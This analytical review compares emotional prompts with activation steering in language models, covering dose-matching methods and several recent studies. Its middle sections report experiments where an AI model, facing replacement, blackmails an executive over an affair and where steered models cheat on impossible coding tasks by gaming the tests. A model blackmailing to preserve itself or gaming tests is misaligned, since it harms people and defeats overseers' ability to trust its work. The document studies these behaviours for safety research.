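This can happen because each layer adds to the output of earlier ones. Suppose the prompt shifts the activation at some layer by (6, 0). With one method, earlier layers have already shifted the activation by (5, −1), so the method adds (1, 1) at this layer. With another, the earlier shift is (5, 1), so the method adds (1, −1). Both reach (6, 0), although the vectors they add are at right angles. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that such a vector doesn't necessarily reflect what the prompt does at that layer. They recommend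 replacing the prompt's effect one layer at a time while leaving the rest of the run prompted.

For emotional prompts, this means that we should compare the total shifts, not the vectors a researcher adds.

### Evidence and prior odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common account of prompting and steering that describes the model's output rather than its activations. It treats the model as if it had a degree of belief in a concept, such as that it is playing a psychopath. In Bayesian reasoning, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its prior odds multiplied by the strength of that evidence. On this account, text in the context supplies evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior odds.

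Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1 − α)

Here m is the steering strength, a is the change in log odds per unit of steering, and b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. N is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ scales their effect. If α is above zero, each further example adds less than the one before. The steering term is linear because a linear readout changes in proportion to the amount of the vector added.

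The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by asking whether it would make a given statement. In the psychopathy set, the prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, each with the answer a psychopath would give. They derived the steering vector from contrasting answers and added it at one layer.

For a worked case, let b = −4, a = 1, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. These values are made up for illustration. With nine examples and no steering, the log odds are −4 + √9 = −1, so the probability of the psychopath's answer is 1/(1 + e), or 27%. Steering at strength 2 raises the log odds to +1 and the probability to 73%. Other cases are as follows:

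| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Steering at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |

The same steering adds 10 percentage points with no examples but 46 with nine, even though it adds exactly 2 to the log odds each time. The model therefore predicts that a prompt and a vector that each do little can cause a large change together. It also predicts the number of examples at which the psychopath's answer becomes more likely than not:

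N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1 − α))

In the example, N* is 4² = 16 without steering and 2² = 4 with it.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four parameters to average answers for each set of questions, then predicted the answers at steering strengths they had left out. Across five personas, the predictions correlated with the real probabilities at 0.98. The correlation was the same in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The formula fails under very strong steering, when the probabilities approach 50% whatever the context, and steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as Phi-4-mini.

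But a good fit doesn't show that the two methods create the same internal state. Suppose the model's log odds are the sum of two coordinates, and examples change one while steering changes the other. The effects would add up exactly as predicted, even though the two shifts are at right angles. Mishra and colleagues similarly object that steering and prompting can have like effects on behaviour without being equivalent inside the model. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) also warns that a vector can induce the behaviour shown in a prompt's examples without capturing the whole computation those examples cause.

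Bigelow and colleagues mention happiness only to illustrate what a steering vector should do, and most of their prompts supply evidence by repeating examples. An emotional message is usually a single piece of text, but we could still treat it as evidence of some fixed strength. We could then combine a mildly anxious message with weak fear steering, for instance, and test whether their effects on the log odds add. If they do, a fear vector too weak to change the model's advice by itself could change it after an anxious message.

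### From traits to expressed emotion

Apart from the stories, this evidence is mainly about personas and traits, so applying it to expressed emotion is an inference. There are some signs that it applies. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) steers with emotion vectors and reports that a fixed strength often doesn't suit different contexts. Its method learns a strength for each scenario but still adds a single direction.

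Wang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen may show the same problem. Their sadness circuit, which added the same activation differences for every event, mostly failed when the outcome was good, but the instruction to be sad usually worked for good outcomes too. Suppose a reply is sad when its activation is above zero, and that replies to bad outcomes start at −1 and replies to good outcomes at −5. Adding 3 makes only the replies to bad outcomes sad. Adding 6 makes both sad, but moves the replies to bad outcomes much further than necessary. An instruction could avoid this by also shrinking the difference between the two, which a fixed vector cannot do at the point where it is added.

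Cheng and Kriegeskorte's method could test this explanation. Researchers could run the model on the same events with and without "Always reply in sadness", fit the five maps, and insert the mapped activations into the runs without the instruction. If a shift produced sad replies to good news as often as an affine map did, a fixed vector would be enough, and the failures in Qwen would have to come from the choice of vector, layer or strength.

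## Whether prompted and injected emotion change behaviour alike

An emotion vector may change a model's decisions in the same way as an emotional prompt even if it only roughly reproduces the prompt's effect on the activations. In experiments on blackmail, cheating and gambling, prompts and vectors for the same emotion usually push a choice in the same direction, though often by different amounts, and occasionally push it in opposite directions. The differences are hard to interpret because most of these experiments didn't check whether the prompt and the vector evoked the emotion equally strongly.

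### Desperation and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that a new system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers tested whether Alex would use the affair to blackmail Kyle. They used an earlier snapshot of the model because the final one recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not resort to blackmail.

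To study the effect of prompts, the researchers wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario and ran each fifty times. The versions that drew more blackmail had higher readings on the "desperate" vector and lower readings on the "calm" vector. This pattern held for readings taken from the prompt, the colon after "Assistant", a fixed opening that every reply shared, and the rest of the reply.

We would expect this pattern if the scenario made the model desperate and desperation led to blackmail, but the evidence is weak. All fifty runs of a version share the same text up to the end of the fixed opening, so the 300 runs give only six independent readings at that point. With six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The versions also differ in content, and if Alex has more to lose in one of them, that could raise both the reading and the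 blackmail rate without desperation causing the blackmail. The readings from the replies don't solve this problem, because a model that has decided on blackmail will probably write desperate-sounding text.

The readings from the prompt also reflect other people's desperation. In one transcript, the vector became much more active when Kyle wrote to someone who had seen him with the other woman, "I'm begging you to keep this private." The model can infer from Kyle's plea how much leverage it has. Making Kyle more frantic could raise the reading and lead to more blackmail even if the model represented Alex as calm. The reading at the colon is safer because the vectors there mostly follow the emotion of the coming reply.

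Steering provides the causal evidence. In one version of the scenario, the researchers added or subtracted the vectors at a strength of 0.05:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards desperate | 72% |
| Against calm | 66% |
| Against desperate | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% |

Adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects, so the increase in blackmail can't be due to a general disturbance of the model. Unpleasant emotion alone doesn't explain it either, because the happy and sad vectors both reduced blackmail. Steering against nervousness increased blackmail, and the model's output then sounded confident and contained few moral reservations.

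With the angry vector, the blackmail rate peaked at a steering strength of about 0.025 and then fell. At 0.1, the model angrily told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Steering against calm at 0.1 often had the same result. Some unsteered replies with very low calm readings also exposed the affair to the whole company. This is a more specific match between prompted and injected emotion than a rise in blackmail, although the frantic text in those replies could have caused the low readings.

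### Cheating without visible emotion

The same researchers gave the model seven programming tasks for which no legitimate solution passes all the tests. Steering with the desperate vector raised the rate of cheating from about 5% at a strength of −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. With the calm vector, the rate fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range.

In one task, the model has to add up a list of numbers faster than Python's built-in function can. The numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced, so a simple formula gives the right total, but it would fail on other lists. Without steering, the model used this formula 30% of the time. Steering towards desperate or against calm at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 100%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0%.

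The desperate vector also became active in this task without steering. In one transcript, its reading started low, rose as the model's attempts failed, and fell once the trick passed the tests. Nobody in the conversation expressed an emotion, so the failed tests acted as an emotional situation. Together with the steering results, this makes it plausible that failure leads to cheating partly through the desperate vector. But this is only one transcript, and a model that keeps failing has an obvious reason to try a trick even without desperation.

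When steered with the desperate vector, the model cheated every time, but its replies showed no clear sign of emotion. Steering against calm produced more visible signs, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Wang and colleagues judged their Llama vectors by the tone of the replies, which would have missed the desperate vector's effect here. An emotional prompt could likewise change what a model does while its reply stays businesslike.

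### Whether 0.05 is a natural amount

These experiments show that a desperate vector can make Claude blackmail and cheat. Whether a prompt can do the same through this vector depends partly on how a strength of 0.05 compares with the changes that prompts produce. Sofroniew and colleagues give steering strengths as fractions of the average activation length, but they give the blackmail readings in standard deviations, calculated over more than 6,000 transcripts. If the vector has length 1, steering at one layer changes the reading there by

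αL / σ standard deviations

where α is the steering strength, L is the average activation length, and σ is the standard deviation of the readings. If σ is 5% of L, a strength of 0.05 moves the reading by one standard deviation, which is well within the range of ordinary prompts. If σ is 1% of L, it moves the reading by five, which hardly any prompt would do. The two scales alone don't tell us which is closer to the truth.

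We can still estimate what a smaller dose would do. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering changes the log odds of a behaviour in proportion to its strength. Raising the blackmail rate from 22% to 72% adds about 2.2 to the log odds. Subtracting 2.2 instead predicts a rate of 3%, close to the 0% Sofroniew and colleagues observed, so the rule seems reasonable here. A strength of 0.01 would then add 0.44, raising the rate from 22% to about 30%. If two versions of the scenario differed in desperation by the equivalent of 0.01, we could attribute a difference of around 8 percentage points to desperation, and anything beyond that would need another explanation.

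Dose also matters for the 0% result. If the scenario raised desperation by the equivalent of 0.01, subtracting 0.05 would remove more than the scenario added and leave the model much less desperate than it is in an ordinary conversation. To show that the scenario leads to blackmail through desperation, researchers would have to subtract only the amount it added.

Steering strengths aren't comparable across models either. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* steered nine models with happy vectors at similar relative strengths, 0.02 to 0.03. The reading on the vector rose by 16 in one Llama model and by 7,591 in a Gemma model. The paper attributes much of this variation to anisotropy, the degree to which a model's activations point in similar directions, rather than to how strongly the models represent emotion.

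### Pressure in two small models

The strength of prompted and injected emotion is easier to compare when the vectors are taken from emotional prompts, because the prompts' own effect provides the scale. Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, used such vectors in two Qwen 3.5 models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. The models attempted four impossible coding tasks, such as finding the largest number in any list without looking through it. Each model then received a follow-up message with one of several emotional framings, and Usman searched its final answer for words that suggested honesty or a shortcut.

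The table shows some of the results for the smaller model, with 20 runs per framing. The distance is the length of the average difference between the activations under a framing and those under a calm follow-up, measured at the last token of the answer in the final layer.

| Framing | Distance from calm | Shortcut words | Honesty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Pressure | 24.1 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
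| Threat | 27.8 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Curiosity | 34.8 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Approval | 39.2 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Urgency | 41.0 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The pressure framing had the largest effect on shortcuts, but it moved the activations less than any other framing. The total size of an internal shift is therefore a poor measure of its effect on behaviour, since most of the shift may be unrelated to that behaviour.

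The effect of the pressure framing may not be emotional, because the message gave permission to cheat: "A narrow shortcut is acceptable if it gets the visible checks green." The search also counted "narrow shortcut" as a sign of cheating, so a model could have been counted as cheating for repeating the message. Only three of the 20 answers passed all the visible tests while failing hidden ones.

Usman then steered both models along the direction from calm to pressure and tested them on four questions, each with two answers, A and B. The table shows the average probability of B, the shortcut.

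| Model | No steering | Towards pressure | Towards calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 15.8% | 11.8% | 27.2% |
| 2 billion | 51.8% | 58.7% | 44.8% |

The larger model moved in the expected direction and the smaller one in the opposite direction. Usman suggests that the larger model may have more coherent internal mechanisms for honesty, but also that four questions may be too few to show a stable effect.

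The steering vector had a length of 4, about 12% of the shift that prompts caused between calm and pressure in the smaller model (34.2) and 22% in the larger one (18.2). Steering this weak could explain a small effect, but it doesn't easily explain a reversed one.

The vector may simply have made one of the letters more likely. Usman added it at the final layer, after which the model only converts the activation into probabilities for the next token, so no later layers could process the vector as pressure and apply it to the question. If the vector happened to make the letter B slightly more likely in one model and less likely in the other, it would produce the same results. Making A the shortcut in some of the questions would test this.

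Random vectors would be another useful control. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered more than twenty small models playing economic games. They didn't use emotional prompts, so their results don't compare the two routes. In Qwen3-4B, emotion vectors moved choices by an average of 23.9% of the possible range and random vectors by 24.5%, so a change in behaviour alone doesn't show that a vector's emotional content caused it. The emotion vectors differed mainly in the direction they moved choices. In a small Llama model, they moved choices towards the typical human response by an average of 6.3% of the range, compared with 0.6% for random vectors. In several other models, this advantage was close to zero.

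### The same decisions under instructions and vectors

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Sparks of Rationality*, using both prompts and vectors to induce emotions in the same decision tasks. Their prompts instruct the model to pretend to feel an emotion, such as fear, at a strength from very low to very high. Their vectors come from the same labelled Reddit comments that Sun and colleagues used. The main results are for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

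These tasks involve unrelated choices, which can show whether a model has adopted an emotion. In one, the model chooses between a certain sum and a gamble, such as $20 for sure or a 40% chance of $55. The gamble is worth $22 on average, and the unsteered model nearly always took whichever option was worth more. When the researchers told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled. Under a fear vector, it gambled less than it did unsteered, but was still more willing to gamble when the gamble was worth more.

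| Decision | Emotion | Effect of the instruction | Effect of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain sum or a gamble | Fear | Almost no gambling | Less gambling, still sensitive to the payoff |
| A certain sum or a gamble | Anger | Much more gambling, even at poor odds | Somewhat more gambling |
| A coin flip that can lose money | Fear | Rejects every flip | Wants a larger gain to accept |
| How much money to give away | Sadness | Gives more | Gives more |
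| Known or unknown odds | Sadness | Prefers known odds slightly more | Prefers known odds less |
| Price to pay for ordinary goods | Disgust | Falls from $7.89 to $4.82 | Rises from $7.89 to $10.14 |
| Public assistance for people in hardship | Anger | No consistent change | Recommends more |

In the first four rows, the instruction and the vector shifted the model's behaviour in the same direction. Disgust also made its moral judgements harsher, whether prompted or injected. The instructions generally had larger effects, and Tak and colleagues describe the steering effects as more like those in people but less reliable across tasks and models. But in versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, instructions often had weak or inconsistent effects on how severely the model judged wrongdoers, while anger vectors had comparatively large effects.

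The refusal to gamble sounds more extreme than it is. Tak and colleagues describe the value of a sum x to the model as x to the power ρ, where a ρ below 1 means that each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. Strong fear steering lowered ρ from about 1 to about 0.8. If the model takes the probability at face value, a 40% chance of a gain G is then as good as a certain $20 when

0.4 × G^0.8 = 20^0.8

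which gives a G of about $63. Such a gamble is worth $25 on average, 26% more than the certain sum. But the gambles in this test were worth at most 15% more, so even a moderately cautious model would refuse every gamble with a 40% chance. The coin flips are better evidence that the fear instruction had an extreme effect. The instructed model turned down even an equal chance of winning $14 or losing $5. Under fear steering, the model mostly wanted gains up to about one and a half times the possible loss.

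Prompting and steering also differed in how intensity affected the model's choices. Telling the model to feel only mild fear still brought gambling close to zero, whereas increasing the steering strength changed its choices gradually at first. Very strong steering made its choices less sensitive to the payoff.

The opposite effects in the table are harder to attribute to dose. If disgust simply lowered the price the model would pay, changing the dose would change the size of the drop, but wouldn't turn it into a rise. Sadness shows a smaller split of the same kind. The instruction lowered the average price to $7.44, while the vector raised it to $9.95. Tak and colleagues treat the emotional effects in this task as secondary, because even the unsteered model set its selling prices below its buying prices, the reverse of what people do. The vectors may also represent something broader than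 the emotion they are named after. For public assistance, the researchers suggest the anger vector may include moral outrage, which could make a model more generous towards someone who has been unlucky.

### Thinking about fear and thinking fearfully

The models' written reasoning suggests that instructions and vectors can lead to the same answer in different ways. Tak and colleagues asked a larger Qwen model to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The model was indifferent without an induced emotion, but chose the $100 when given either a fear instruction or a fear vector.

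The instructed model first noted that "the user wants me to pretend to be a human experiencing fear", then reasoned that a frightened person would want the security of immediate money. The steered model wrote that it was shaking, repeatedly lost track of the question and at several points thought it had to name the *worse* option. It answered "B", the $100, without settling what the question was. If it still thought it was naming the worse option, its answer meant that it preferred the other one.

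These are single examples, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that determines its answer. But they illustrate why the same behaviour doesn't prove the same internal state. The instructed model seems to have used fear as a premise in an argument about what to choose. This is closer to reading an emotion as content than to adopting it, even though fear governed an unrelated choice. A test based only on the choice would have classified it as adoption.

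The difference between prompting and steering may shrink as the model writes. Tak and colleagues steered the model during its reasoning but not during its final answer. In several tasks, the effect was broadly the same as when they steered both, so much of it must pass through the reasoning. Once the steered model has written "I'm shaking", those words are in its context and can affect the answer as an emotional prompt would. The answer can also draw on the altered activations at those words. Researchers could separate the two influences by giving the text of the steered model's reasoning to an unsteered copy and asking for the answer.

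Reasoning may also strengthen a vector's effect. Lin and colleagues found that 18 of 23 models changed their choices more under steering when reasoning step by step. They suggest that an early bias can reinforce itself more over a longer chain of thought.

### Matching the dose

Comparing behaviour alone can make a shared state look like two different ones, and two different states look shared. Suppose a model will choose the safer of two phone contracts with log odds

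−1 + 0.5r + c

where r is the reading on a fear vector, and c is anything else that favours the safer contract, such as an argument that frightened people should avoid risk. Without any fear or argument, the probability is 27%. Compare two messages with a steering vector:

| Cause | Fear reading r | Other influence c | Probability of the safer contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 2 | 0 | 50% |
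| Second message | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Fear vector | 6 | 0 | 88% |

The first message, like the vector, works entirely through the fear direction, but its effect is much smaller because the dose is a third as large. The second message has exactly the same effect as the vector, but most of that effect comes from something other than the fear direction. If we compared only behaviour, we would wrongly conclude that the vector works like the second message rather than the first.

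Weakening the vector until it gives a reading of 2 solves both problems. The vector then produces the safer choice 50% of the time, which matches the first message and shows that the second message must also influence the choice in some other way. To do this in a real model, researchers would measure how far the prompt raises the reading, then adjust the steering strength until the vector raises it by the same amount. The reading should come from a layer after the steered ones and cover the tokens where the model makes its decision. The probe also has to represent the right person's emotion. Otherwise, researchers could match a steering vector to Kyle's desperation instead of the Assistant's.

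It is better to compare prompts and vectors at several strengths, because the effect of an emotion can reverse as it gets stronger. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen model along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). On reasoning tasks, moderately raised arousal improved performance by 4.7% over the neutral state, but higher arousal made it worse. A mild prompt and a strong vector could therefore have opposite effects while acting through the same direction. This might explain the opposite effects of disgust on prices, but testing it would require measuring the price at several steering strengths.

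*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) came close to such a comparison. Fan had a Llama model play 100 people and write about a time they had felt grateful or had lacked control, a standard way to induce emotion in psychology experiments. In other runs, Fan skipped the writing task and added a vector, taken from what real people had written, to the model's activations. A steering strength of about 2.7 reproduced the writing task's effect on a question that checked for gratitude, and higher strengths overshot it. The vector could replace the writing task on some measures but not others.

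This study matched the prompt and the vector using the model's own answers rather than a probe, but it illustrates a general limit of matching. A steering strength that makes the two equal on one measure may leave them unequal on another. If the prompt acted only through the vector's direction, a correctly matched strength should make them equal on every measure.

The six versions of the blackmail scenario would be good for testing this with a probe. Researchers could measure the difference in desperate readings between the versions that drew the most and least blackmail, at the colon and through the fixed opening of the reply. They could then add that difference to the activations in the version that drew the least blackmail and subtract it from those in the version that drew the most. If desperation accounts for the gap, the two blackmail rates should roughly swap. If the rates barely move,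 something else in the version that drew the most blackmail, such as a stronger motive or more leverage over Kyle, must be responsible.
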